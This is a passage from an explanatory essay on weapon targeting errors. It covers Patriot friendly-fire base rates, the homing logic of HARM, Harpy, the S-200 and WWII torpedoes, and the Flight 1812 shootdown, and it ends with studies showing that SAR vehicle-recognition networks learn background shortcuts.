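In the third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 two days after the loss of the Tornado. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a 2004 news story. Because a person chose the target and the Patriot did not fire, the incident provides little evidence about how Patriot classifies what it detects.

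The other two incidents look very rare relative to the number of coalition flights but alarmingly common relative to the number of Patriot engagements. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or single flights. Hawley's article for Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), counts 11 engagements by US Patriots, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft.

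There may have been a twelfth engagement. Military.com's *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a log from about 12 hours before the Tornado was lost, in which a battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and fired a missile before the crew could override it.

| Errors | Out of | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 friendly aircraft shot down | about 41,000 coalition sorties | 0.005% |
| 2 friendly aircraft shot down | 11 engagements by US Patriots | 18% |
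| 2 friendly aircraft and 1 false track | 12 engagements, with the one in the log | 25% |
| 1 friendly aircraft shot down | 1 engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile | 100% |

The first rate is roughly a pilot's risk of being shot down on a given flight. The second is the chance that a Patriot, once it fires, is firing at a friend. They differ so much because friendly aircraft were everywhere and enemy missiles were scarce:

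share of engagements against friends = F × e ÷ (F × e + H × d)

Here F is the number of friendly flights, e is the chance of shooting down each one, H is the number of hostile missiles, and d is the chance of engaging each one. With 41,000 flights, an error rate of 1 in 20,500, and nine missiles all engaged, the share is 2 ÷ 11. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and the Patriots had engaged them all, the share would have been 2 ÷ 902, or 0.2%, with the same radars, criteria and crews. With only nine missiles, a share of 1% would have required an error rate of about 1 in 450,000 flights.

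A change in the mix of friendly and hostile tracks is therefore a distribution shift, even if every jet and missile looks on radar exactly as it did in testing. Suppose a certain flight profile is 1,000 times as likely to come from a missile as from an aircraft. If half of all tracks are missiles, a track with that profile is almost certainly a missile. If aircraft outnumber missiles by 4,000 to 1, the Defense Science Board's rounded figure for Iraq, the odds are four to one that a track with the same profile is an aircraft, and firing is no longer reasonable.

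Patriot's designers had prepared for something closer to the first case. The Defense Science Board said its largely automatic operation, with operators who trusted the software, was designed for heavy missile attacks and suited Iraq poorly. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Engineers adapted its engagement logic for Patriot, which works in the much more crowded air below. Moyes's engine-heat weapon has the same problem when it is moved from empty desert to a busy road.

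Sorties are a poor measure of exposure to Patriot batteries, since some flights never came near one and others passed several. With about 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so the error rate per sighting was far lower than 1 in 20,500.

There were also more hostile tracks than the nine that Patriots engaged. Military.com's *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report of 23 Iraqi launches, which would cut the ratio to about 1,800 to 1. In Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, CENTCOM said Patriots had not fired at six missiles because of where those missiles were expected to land.

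The biggest weakness is the small number of events. If each engagement is treated as an independent trial, 2 errors in 11 are compatible with a long-run error rate of about 2% to 52%. The two errors also had different causes, so a single rate for both may not predict much about either.

Even so, the 18% figure probably makes the software look more reliable than it was. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. Many may never have met the conditions for a launch, but crews deliberately ignored others, so the count of 11 engagements partly reflects human decisions to overrule the software.

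### What the inquiries recommended

The RAF board made 12 recommendations. Those in the published summary deal mostly with British equipment and planning, including research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination of airspace use. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should exchange a test query and reply after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every type of IFF failure. The Patriot criteria were American, so the board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up on what the US did.

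The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, which had also performed badly in many training exercises, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also recommended better links between air defence systems and more operator control over each battery, with new software, displays and training to support that control. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists changes already under way, including satellite radio for battalion command posts and software that better classified objects and matched tracks. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal. When it is on, the system cannot fire at a track until an operator explicitly consents.

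Reliable IFF reduces the number of friendly aircraft that match the proxy, tighter criteria narrow the proxy, and better track matching should help against ghost tracks. A consent button leaves these faults in place and relies on a person to notice the error, perhaps within a minute, after hours in which nothing has happened. Hawley considers people very poor at that job, and says an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

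Restricting the weapon can also weaken missile defence. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to shoot at it. Fortunately, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire.

By 2017, the Army had added incidents like those in Iraq to its training and accepted that the system could be wrong. Yet Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. *Machine Failing* blames the Army's process for buying software, in which operators first try a system when its basic design is already too expensive to change.

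### Friendly fire since 2003

Patriot may have shot down another friendly jet in August 2024, when Ukraine lost an F-16 during a Russian missile and drone attack. According to *F-16 fighter jet in Ukraine unlikely shot down by 'friendly fire'* (Hodunova, 2024), The Telegraph wrote in the following days that early findings pointed to a Patriot, while American officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely. According to a Russian report, Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта причина уничтожения истребителя F-16 ВСУ собственным ЗРК Patriot* (2025), The Wall Street Journal later described the loss as friendly fire and blamed the absence of Link 16, a network through which aircraft share their positions with air defences. Lenta.ru adds that Ukraine has not officially confirmed this account. If it is correct, the battery lacked information about which aircraft were friendly, much as the one in Kuwait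 did, but this would not show that broad criteria were to blame again.

The two best-known cases of 2026 probably did not involve Patriot. On 2 March, local time, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian air attacks, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a ground battery. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited sources who said a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

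A closer parallel to 2003 occurred in the Red Sea, where an American warship shot down a US Navy Super Hornet after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. As in 2003, an aircraft was misidentified as a missile, but that alone does not show whether the error came from a sensor, a written rule or a person.

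On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports CENTCOM's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Anews' *US military probes possible friendly fire in F-16 crash* (2026) cites one official as saying that a second F-16 may have mistakenly locked on to the first while the first was trying to intercept an Iranian cruise missile. If the second pilot was after the same missile, the lock may have landed on the wrong object, which would explain the error without a rule that confuses jets with missiles.

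## Missiles and torpedoes that home on an emission or an echo

A missile that locks on to the wrong object usually steers toward it as well as it would have steered toward the right one, because its steering depends only on where a signal is coming from.

Most homing missiles use a method called proportional navigation. Sailors know the principle: if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two ships will collide. A missile's seeker, the receiver in its nose, measures how fast the line from the missile to the signal's source is rotating. The missile then turns to stop the rotation:

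sideways acceleration = N × closing speed × rotation rate of the line of sight

Engineers choose the constant N, usually between 3 and 5. Suppose N is 4, the missile is closing at 1,000 metres per second, and the line of sight is rotating by half a degree per second. The missile then accelerates sideways at about 35 metres per second squared, or 3.6 times gravity. As the turn takes effect, the line of sight rotates more slowly and the missile straightens out.

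The formula does not represent what the source is, so engineers separately choose which signals the seeker will accept, and that choice determines the weapon's proxy.

### HARM and Harpy

The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) is the type of weapon the Patriot crew in Kuwait mistook the Tornado for. According to Air Combat Command's *AGM-88 HARM* (2022), an antenna in the nose picks up radar emissions over a broad range of frequencies, and the missile steers by proportional guidance. In pre-briefed mode, an aircrew launches HARM toward a known radar from up to 150 kilometres away, and the seeker locks on once it is close enough to detect the emission.

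The radar's operators can defeat the missile by switching the radar off, which leaves HARM with no signal to follow. This is a capability failure. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, a missile in pre-briefed mode that has not yet locked on will destroy itself so that it doesn't fall unguided on friendly forces. The operators could also leave a cheap transmitter running nearby that imitates the radar. If HARM flies accurately into the transmitter, that is a proxy error. Friendly radars emit too, and in 2003 an American F-16 pilot attacked a friendly Patriot battery.

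Harpy, an Israeli drone with a built-in warhead, uses the same kind of proxy but leaves more of the choice to the weapon. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Such weapons can search for missile sites whose positions are unknown at launch, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. According to CEPA's *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, Harpy can search for up to nine hours and attack emitters without human supervision.

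A crew that fires HARM in pre-briefed mode has a particular radar in mind. Harpy's users instead choose an area and a period of time, and anything that emits a matching signal there can become the target. If an allied unit drives into the area in the seventh hour and turns on a matching radar, accurate steering will take the drone to it. Both weapons are programmed to use a signal as a proxy for the intended target, but Harpy's users have to predict everything that might match it for hours after launch.

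### How an S-200 follows an echo

The S-200, a Soviet air defence missile from the 1960s, doesn't need its target to emit anything. A radar on the ground supplies the signal, and the missile follows the reflection. The sequence below comes from Kopp (2009), in *Almaz 5V21/28 / S-200VE Vega*:

1. The battery's radar tracks an aircraft and points a continuous beam at it.
2. The missile's seeker locks on to the reflection while the missile is still on the launcher.
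3. In flight, an antenna in the tail receives the beam directly. The missile compares this with the reflection, whose frequency shifts with the target's motion.
4. The missile steers by proportional navigation. For targets beyond about 70 to 80 kilometres, it first flies a simpler course that saves energy.
5. A fuse that also responds to the reflected beam sets off the warhead near the target, spraying it with about 37,000 metal balls.

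The proxy is a moving object that reflects this particular beam. Engineers built this proxy into the missile's circuits, which used vacuum tubes in early versions, and no part of it came from training data.

### Siberia Airlines Flight 1812

On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian forces fired an S-200 missile from the coast of Crimea at a practice drone. The missile destroyed a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner flying over the Black Sea from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, killing all 78 people on board.

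The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents for a group of former Soviet states, identified the missile, its warhead and its launch position near Feodosia. Its concluding statement, reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Tupolev Tu-154M RA-85693, Thursday 4 October 2001*, does not explain why the missile went to the airliner. Kyiv Post's *Anatomy of a disaster* reports Russian investigators' preliminary findings that the warhead exploded 15 metres above the aircraft and 350 metal balls pierced it.

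The missile's final approach therefore worked very well, but why it approached an airliner is less certain. The best-known account is that the practice target disappeared. According to CSIS's *S-200 (SA-5 Gammon)*, a missile from the newer S-300 system destroyed the drone, and the S-200 flew on until it hit the airliner. StrategyPage (2001), a military news site, adds that the S-200 found no target, searched and found the Tupolev. The manufacturer reportedly said that such "retargeting" was possible but not supposed to happen.

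Sergei Balabanov, a Ukrainian counterintelligence officer who was at the command post, describes a different order of events in the Investigative Committee of Russia's *Интервью старшего следователя-криминалиста Южного следственного управления на транспорте Сергея Бойко* (2016). He says the S-200 lost its lock while the drone was still flying. The crew told the general in charge that the missile had to be destroyed, but the general never gave the order and then had an S-300 fired at the drone. Balabanov believes the S-200's radar mistook the airliner for the target because the airliner was in the firing sector and moving at about the drone's speed.

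Balabanov had opposed the exercise beforehand, and a Russian state body published his account two years after Russia and Ukraine came into open conflict, so both he and the publisher had reasons to blame the Ukrainian command. But his account agrees with the CIA's *Ukraine* (2001), an intelligence brief written six days after the crash, which reports that Russian experts on the joint investigation thought the radar had locked on to the wrong target.

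Some accounts attribute the missile's change of direction to the strength of the echo. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukrainian Missile Downs Russian Jet*, for example, cites the drone's weaker radar signal. Size alone probably can't explain the change, because an echo also weakens with distance. The beam spreads out on the way to the object and the reflection spreads out again on the way back, so at launch the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance.

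Kyiv Post reports that the airliner was about 240 kilometres from the launch site and that the firing was supposed to stay within a 39-kilometre zone. If the drone was 40 kilometres away, the airliner was six times as far. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so the airliner, a Tupolev, would have had to reflect about 1,300 times (6⁴) as much as the drone to match its echo. A Tupolev does reflect far more than a small drone, but once the missile had lost the drone, it could home on the airliner even if the airliner's echo was weaker.

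An S-200 missile has no radar beam of its own, so the airliner must still have been in the ground radar's beam. The beam may have caught both aircraft. Sergei Boyko, a Russian investigator interviewed alongside Balabanov, says the two overlapped on the Ukrainian radar. Otherwise, the ground radar must have been tracking the airliner, and the missile was following exactly the signal the battery gave it.

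Either way, the final error was a proxy error, because the missile worked as built and followed a moving object that reflected its beam. In Balabanov's version, a capability failure came first, because the S-200, which he says was best suited to shooting at bombers, could not keep tracking a small drone. If the S-300 had already destroyed the drone, there was no such failure, and the written proxy is enough to explain the strike once the airliner was in the beam.

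A self-destruct rule like HARM's might not have saved the airliner. HARM destroys itself when it has no signal to follow, but the S-200 had one once it was receiving the Tupolev's echo. Someone on the ground would have had to recognise that it was the wrong echo and destroy the missile.

### What Ukraine disputed

Ukraine at first denied that its missile could have hit the airliner. Jamestown Foundation lists several denials, some of which contradict each other. The defence ministry's press service said the missiles had a range of only 10 kilometres, while the navy said firing began after the crash. The commander of the air defence forces said 21 of the 23 missiles fired had hit their targets and the other two had blown themselves up. Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Admits to Downing Russian Airliner* (2001) reports that the defence minister then accepted responsibility on 19 October and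 that President Leonid Kuchma apologised to the families five days later.

The dispute resumed when relatives of some victims sued. In 2007, an appeal court in Kyiv rejected their claim, upholding a lower court's view that the Interstate Aviation Committee's findings did not support the committee's conclusion. According to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Court Decides Missile Not Behind Crash*, the court did not consider what had caused the crash, so its ruling is weak evidence that a missile was not responsible.

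The government's lawyer, Andriy Kozlov, objected more specifically that the committee's documents gave launch times that differed by up to a minute, and that the investigators had miscalculated how far the missile could have flown. Nobody had found any part of the missile at the crash site except metal balls. Kozlov said these varied, while the balls in an S-200 warhead are usually identical. He also pointed out that some of the committee's material described a loss of control over the missile, while elsewhere the report described radar following the airliner until the explosion.

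The objection about distance does not seem strong. At Kopp's cruising speed of 1,400 metres per second, the missile would cover 240 kilometres in just under three minutes, which fits the times Kyiv Post reports, 12:41 for the launch and 12:44 for the explosion. Jamestown Foundation puts the distance at about 300 kilometres and the flight time at four minutes, which also fits that speed. Kopp lists a range of only 240 kilometres for this version of the missile, but Balabanov says that its documents gave 255 and that it could sometimes fly more than 300.

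The metal balls are harder to judge. Kopp lists two possible weights for them, 2 and 3.5 grams, so some variation in weight may not rule out an S-200. Ukraine's defence ministry also argued that the missile's identification system would have prevented it from striking a Soviet-made airliner. Kopp, however, places that equipment at the battery's command post, where it could help the crew before launch but not redirect a missile in flight.

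Kozlov's last point is more useful for working out what happened. A crew can lose control of a missile while a radar beam stays on an airliner, so the two statements can both be true. If they are, it is more likely that the ground radar was tracking the Tupolev. There is strong evidence that an S-200 hit the airliner, but much weaker evidence about which part of the system picked up the wrong echo.

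### Torpedoes and noisemakers

The airliner matched the missile's proxy by accident, but Allied navies in the Second World War deliberately built devices to match the proxy of a German torpedo.

In 1943, German submarines began to use torpedoes that homed on the noise of a ship's propellers. The main type was the T5, or Zaunkönig ("wren"). Such a torpedo carries underwater microphones that point in slightly different directions. If the sound is louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the sound is equally loud on both sides. As the torpedo gets closer, the sound grows louder and its direction becomes clearer. Engineers designed the torpedo to use a loud noise in the water as a proxy for a ship.

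The British countered with Foxer, a device that towed one or two clattering metal noisemakers several hundred metres behind a ship. The noise was far louder than the ship's propellers, so a torpedo would turn toward it, pass it and turn back, circling until the torpedo's battery ran down. The T5 had a range of 5,700 metres at 24 knots, so the decoy had to divert it for less than eight minutes.

Suppose the noisemaker is 300 metres behind the ship and emits ten times the sound power of the propellers. Sound spreading evenly through water weakens with the square of the distance, so the propellers sound louder to a torpedo only when it is more than √10, or about 3.2, times closer to them than to the noisemaker. Directly behind the ship, that means within about 72 metres of the propellers. A torpedo coming from farther back will usually reach the noisemaker first.

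The torpedo's steering works throughout. It finds the loudest source and keeps turning toward it, which is what its designers wanted when the loudest source was a ship. A captain could also stop the engines and drift, leaving the torpedo little to home on. It might then run past the ship, which would be a capability failure. As with HARM, the target can hide its signal or supply a better one, but only supplying a better one exploits the proxy.

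Foxer interfered with the ship's own sonar, but it was quick to deploy. The T5 first saw widespread use in September 1943, and by the end of that month American escorts on the Atlantic route were receiving their own version of the noisemaker. An enemy can easily guess a simple proxy and exploit it without understanding the torpedo's circuits.

The Germans had chosen the proxy themselves, so they could revise it. They developed Zaunkönig II to counter Foxer, but Germany surrendered before they used it in combat. After the war, the US Navy replaced its noisemaker with Fanfare, which imitated the sound of a propeller instead of drowning it out. A torpedo that homes only on propeller-like sounds will ignore a crude clatter, but it can still home on a better imitation.

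### Whether the mistake belongs to the person who fires

Arguably, none of these cases is a targeting error by a weapon. The torpedo went to the loudest noise and the S-200 to an echo of its beam, as their designers intended. On this view, the mistake lies with whoever released the weapon in the wrong place. Scharre, in an article carried by CNAS (2023), compares a homing munition to an attack dog that police send after a suspect. The dog has some freedom in how it reaches the suspect, but a person chose whom to pursue. US policy similarly classes homing munitions as semi-autonomous, according to Watts in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*.

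The objection is strong for Flight 1812, because the same proxy would have done no harm if the airliner had been out of the missile's range. Kyiv Post reports that the closed airspace stretched about 90 kilometres over the sea, and Balabanov says 180. Both figures are well short of the missile's range. Balabanov argues that the closed area should have had a radius of more than 500 kilometres.

This argument has less force for Harpy, because its users may launch it without a particular radar in mind. They can still be at fault for choosing a bad area or too long a search, but their choice is less specific than that of a crew that fires HARM at a known site.

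The objection also concerns blame more than danger, since the people under the weapon face the same threat whether an engineer or a training run produced the proxy. Decoys can work against both kinds of proxy. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes a learned counterpart to Harpy. Developers train an algorithm on a carefully prepared set of pictures, for example of Russian tanks. The munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker and looks for tanks, much like drones that use cameras to recognise objects.

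If an enemy sets up a false radar transmitter and a plywood tank, Harpy may dive on the transmitter and the trained munition on the plywood tank. Both would have steered correctly toward something that matched their proxy. Calling only the trained munition's strike an error would be strange, since its software, like Harpy's, did what its developers had built it to do.

Written and learned proxies differ in how people can discover them before a strike. Engineers can read a written proxy in the design, as with a landmine's trigger weight. Someone who knew how the S-200 worked could have predicted, without firing one, that it might follow an airliner that strayed into its beam. The manufacturer apparently knew this, and anyone planning the exercise that destroyed Flight 1812 could have found it out beforehand. Engineers could tell from the design of Horowitz's munition that it had learned from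 pictures of tanks, but not whether it had learned to respond to the gun, the tracks or the mud around the tanks. To find out, its developers would need trials like the ones that showed the crane-truck drone responded more strongly to raised arms.

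## Radar recognition software that reads the background instead of the vehicle

Researchers have run trials of this sort on software that recognises military vehicles in radar images. They blanked out the vehicle and checked whether a network could still name it. It often could, because the ground around the vehicle was enough to identify it.

The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can map the ground from an aircraft, drone or satellite at night and through cloud. The radar sends pulses to one side of its flight path and times the echoes. Doerry and Dickey explain in *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR)?* that the distance to each reflecting point forms one dimension of the picture. The other dimension runs along the flight path, and fine detail in that direction would normally require a very long antenna. NASA gives the example of a satellite radar with a wavelength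 of about 5 centimetres, which would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to resolve details of 10 metres. Instead, a short antenna records echoes from many positions as it moves, and a computer combines them as if one long antenna had received them.

The radar image resembles a grainy black-and-white photograph, except that brightness shows the strength of the echo. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, where the beam did not reach. The grass, soil and trees around it return a speckled pattern that radar engineers call clutter, and software can learn from this pattern as well as from the vehicle's bright points and shadow.

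### Ten vehicles and the grass around them

The usual test for such software is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images that US military research agencies collected in the 1990s. The images show ten types of vehicle: two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. More than half of the studies on automatic target recognition in SAR images still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Neural networks now label about 99% of its test images correctly.

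That test is easier than it sounds. In the standard version, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees, then labels 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux point out in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) that both groups contain exactly the same vehicles, in the same configuration and at the same positions, so the background repeats along with the vehicle.

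Suppose the T-72 tank stood on thick, damp grass and the bulldozer on a drier patch. Height and moisture change how plants reflect radar, so a network could label both vehicles correctly from the grass alone. Researchers call this a shortcut, a feature that separates the classes in the training data but isn't part of the object to be recognised. If someone drove the bulldozer onto the tank's patch, the network might label it a tank.

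The grass in this example is invented. Outsiders can measure the shortcut but can't say exactly what caused it, because the collection details that might explain the link between vehicle and ground are not public.

### How much the ground contributes

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) traces warnings about MSTAR to 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods scored highly because the training and test images shared background clutter. Belloni and colleagues later blanked out parts of the images given to a trained network. Removing the clutter reduced its accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as much as removing the vehicle, which reduced it to 27%.

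Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, calculated how much each region contributed to a correct label. They divided every image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and replaced regions with faint noise in every possible combination. For each combination, they recorded the network's score for the right answer. The contribution of clutter is the average change in that score when clutter is added:

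⅓ × [score(clutter) − score(nothing)]
+ ⅙ × [score(clutter, vehicle) − score(vehicle)]
+ ⅙ × [score(clutter, shadow) − score(shadow)]
+ ⅓ × [score(all three) − score(vehicle, shadow)]

This average is a Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The weights come from the six orders in which the three regions can be added. For example, clutter comes first in two of those orders, so that case has a weight of one third.

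Across eight networks, clutter supplied between 27% and 50% of the total. ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest clutter share, at 50%, with only 27% coming from the vehicle. It also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%. AM-CNN had almost the reverse shares, with 27% from clutter and 53% from the vehicle, and its accuracy was 97.2%. Someone choosing between these two networks on accuracy alone would have picked the one that relied more on clutter.

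One cue was the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's, which differed between classes in the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues evened out this ratio, clutter contributed less. But the larger networks still used the clutter, probably because they could memorise its texture.

Brightness alone can have a large effect on accuracy. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, noticed that in some MSTAR images prepared for display, the ground around one type of armoured carrier was much brighter than the ground around the howitzer. A network trained on the display images scored 97.2%, but 65.3% on test images with balanced contrast. A network trained on balanced images reached 88.5%, so the vehicles were still mostly recognisable. However, balancing also changes the vehicle's pixels,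 so the background may not account for the whole drop.

### Taking the vehicle away

Shapley values divide up a network's score, but they don't show how many vehicles a network could name from the ground alone. Shaya tested this directly with ConvNeXt-Small, a network that had already learned from ordinary photographs. Each image was 128 pixels on a side, and Shaya placed a square over the vehicle. Separate networks then trained and took the test on four kinds of input:

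- the full image;
- the background only, with the square blanked out;
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square blanked out;
- the mask only, a plain map of where the blank square was, with no radar image at all.

Shaya repeated each run with three random starting points and averaged the results. The square was the same size for every vehicle in a given test, so the software could not use it to learn that a bus was longer than a car.

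On MSTAR, the network identified 99.1% of vehicles correctly from full images. With the central 96 by 96 pixels blanked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, it still identified 73.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Blanking out a smaller square of 64 by 64 pixels raised accuracy only to 74.9%, so the useful information was spread through the background rather than concentrated at the vehicle's edges.

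The score on the vehicle-only images was 98.5%, so a network can do very well on MSTAR without the background. A high score on the full images therefore doesn't show whether a network used the vehicle, the background or both. The background-only score shows that the ground is enough to get most answers right, but not that a network with access to both relies on it. The evidence that networks do rely on the ground comes from the work of Belloni and of Li, and from what happens when the ground changes.

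The square also may not have removed every trace of the vehicle. With the radar looking down at 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow about 9 metres long on flat ground, and the tip may have extended beyond the square. In an earlier experiment that Shaya cites, a network given only the shadows in MSTAR scored 77%. Some of the 73.3% may therefore come from the vehicle's shadow, although another earlier network scored over 40% from clutter alone.

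### A newer set with the same weakness

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used a radar mounted on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses and trucks, in city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare-soil scenes. The vehicles aren't always in the centre of the image. The public release has 97,375 distinct images. Liu and colleagues give a total of 194,324 because they count each image in two coordinate systems.

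The shortcut persisted in the standard test, even though that test mixes all five scenes. Shaya measured accuracies of 90.8% on full images, 87.3% on vehicle-only images and 63.3% with the vehicle blanked out. Guessing would have given 2.5%. The mask-only network scored 5.2%, so the position of the blank square carried a little information about the vehicle, but far too little to explain the 63.3%.

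This is probably due in large part to the test assigning images at random, 70% to training and 30% to testing. If the drone photographs a parked van from twelve directions, some of those views end up in each group, showing the same kerb and the same patch of gravel. Adding more scenes doesn't help much if the network can still learn which van stood beside which kerb.

A network trained on radar images might pay more attention to vehicles than one trained on photographs. To test this, Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a foundation model, which is a network trained broadly so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (*SARATR-X*, 2024) trained it on about 180,000 radar images without labels, partly by having it fill in hidden parts of the images.

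| Images | ConvNeXt-Small | SARATR-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR, full | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR, vehicle removed | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| ATRNet-STAR, full | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| ATRNet-STAR, vehicle removed | 63.3% | 67.5% |

SARATR-X extracted more information from the background on both sets, in every run, while its accuracy on full images was practically the same. Training to fill in hidden patches may have made it good at modelling terrain, since terrain covers most of each image. Shaya suggests this explanation but did not test it, and the comparison covers only one foundation model and one way of adapting it. The result is still a reason not to assume that more radar data will fix the problem. Thorstad argues that wrong goals become rarer as training gets more varied, but this may hold only if the training shows the same vehicle on many kinds of ground.

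### The tank detector that learned the weather

Many people know this problem from a story about an army that trained a network to find tanks in photographs. The network did perfectly until someone noticed that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions, finds no original source. The versions differ on the decade, the country, the number of pictures and whether the clue was weather, time of day or film development. The story probably began with a talk in the early 1960s, where the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that a tank-detecting network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, though nobody seems to have established whether he was right.

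The radar experiments are much better evidence than the story. The images and Shaya's code are public, so anyone can blank out the vehicles and repeat the measurement. The experiments also show how much accuracy the background can supply, while the story only describes a network that was completely fooled.

### When the ground changes

A shortcut does no visible harm while the background stays the same. ATRNet-STAR includes a test in which it changes. The network trains on the two open scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and then has to name the same 40 types of vehicle in the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya ran all four inputs through this test:

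| Input | Training scenes | New scenes | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full image | 96.8% | 22.8% | 74.0 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% | 63.9 |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% | 68.7 |
| Mask only | 6.9% | 5.2% | 1.7 |

The background is little use for identifying vehicles in a new place, where background-only accuracy drops to 6.9%, barely above what the mask alone makes possible. It also misleads the network, which scores 8 points higher in the new scenes when most of the background is hidden. If a network has learned to associate pale gravel with a minibus, pale gravel beside a factory will trigger that association, whatever is parked there.

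The loss on full images can be divided into three parts:

74.0 = 2.1 + 63.9 + 8.0

When the scene changed, the score fell 74.0 points with full images (from 96.8 to 22.8) and 63.9 points with vehicle-only images (from 94.7 to 30.8). The difference between the two drops is the 2.1-point advantage that full images had in the training scenes plus 8.0 points of extra harm from a misleading background. Removing the background therefore recovers 8 of the 74 lost points, or about 11%.

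The gain was 8.6 points in the factory and 8.0 in the city, but 3.9 in the woodland, perhaps because trees interfere with the image of the vehicle itself.

### What happened to the other 64 points

Most of the loss remains when the background is removed, so it looks like a capability failure. Liu and colleagues describe how it could arise. Buildings and roadside trees cast radar shadows that hide parts of a vehicle and weaken its echo. Trees also cause layover. Radar sorts echoes by distance, and the top of a tall tree can be as close to the radar as a car in front of the trunk, so both appear at the same spot in the image. These effects change the vehicle's signature into one the network has never learned to recognise.

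Images from the three cluttered scenes usually still contain enough information to tell the vehicles apart. In the standard test, where networks train on all five scenes, Shaya's vehicle-only network scored 87.3%. About 80% of the images in ATRNet-STAR come from the cluttered scenes, so even if all of the network's errors occurred there, it identified at least about 84% of those vehicles correctly. A network trained only on vehicles in the open can't use that information.

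For that reason, the diagnosis depends partly on whether brief retraining would restore the skill, which is Shah's condition for goal misgeneralization. The 87.3% result doesn't settle this, because that network trained on 28,800 images, too many to count as brief retraining, and had seen other views of the same parked vehicles. The missing experiment would retrain the network from the open scenes on a few hundred images from one factory and test it in another. If accuracy recovered quickly, much of the 64-point drop would look like the result of a bad proxy after all.

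The arithmetic also separates the shortcut from lost capability only roughly, because the "vehicle-only" images contained ground as well. The square around each vehicle was 80 pixels wide, but a typical vehicle fitted into a box of 45 by 45 pixels, which is 32% of the square. More than two thirds of a typical image was therefore ground. The network could have learned from that ground too, in which case the background accounts for more than 8 points.

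Other shortcuts may lie on or around the vehicle. Camus and colleagues trained networks on simulated images and tested them on real ones from MSTAR. Their best existing method scored only 27%, but it scored 54% when they randomly shifted the simulated vehicles by up to five pixels during training. The networks had apparently been relying on the vehicle's exact position in the image. The simulated vehicles also differed from the real ones in details such as a missing fuel barrel, a raised bulldozer blade or a turret pointing the wrong way. A network could use any such detail to identify a T-72, and drawing a square around the tank would not remove it.

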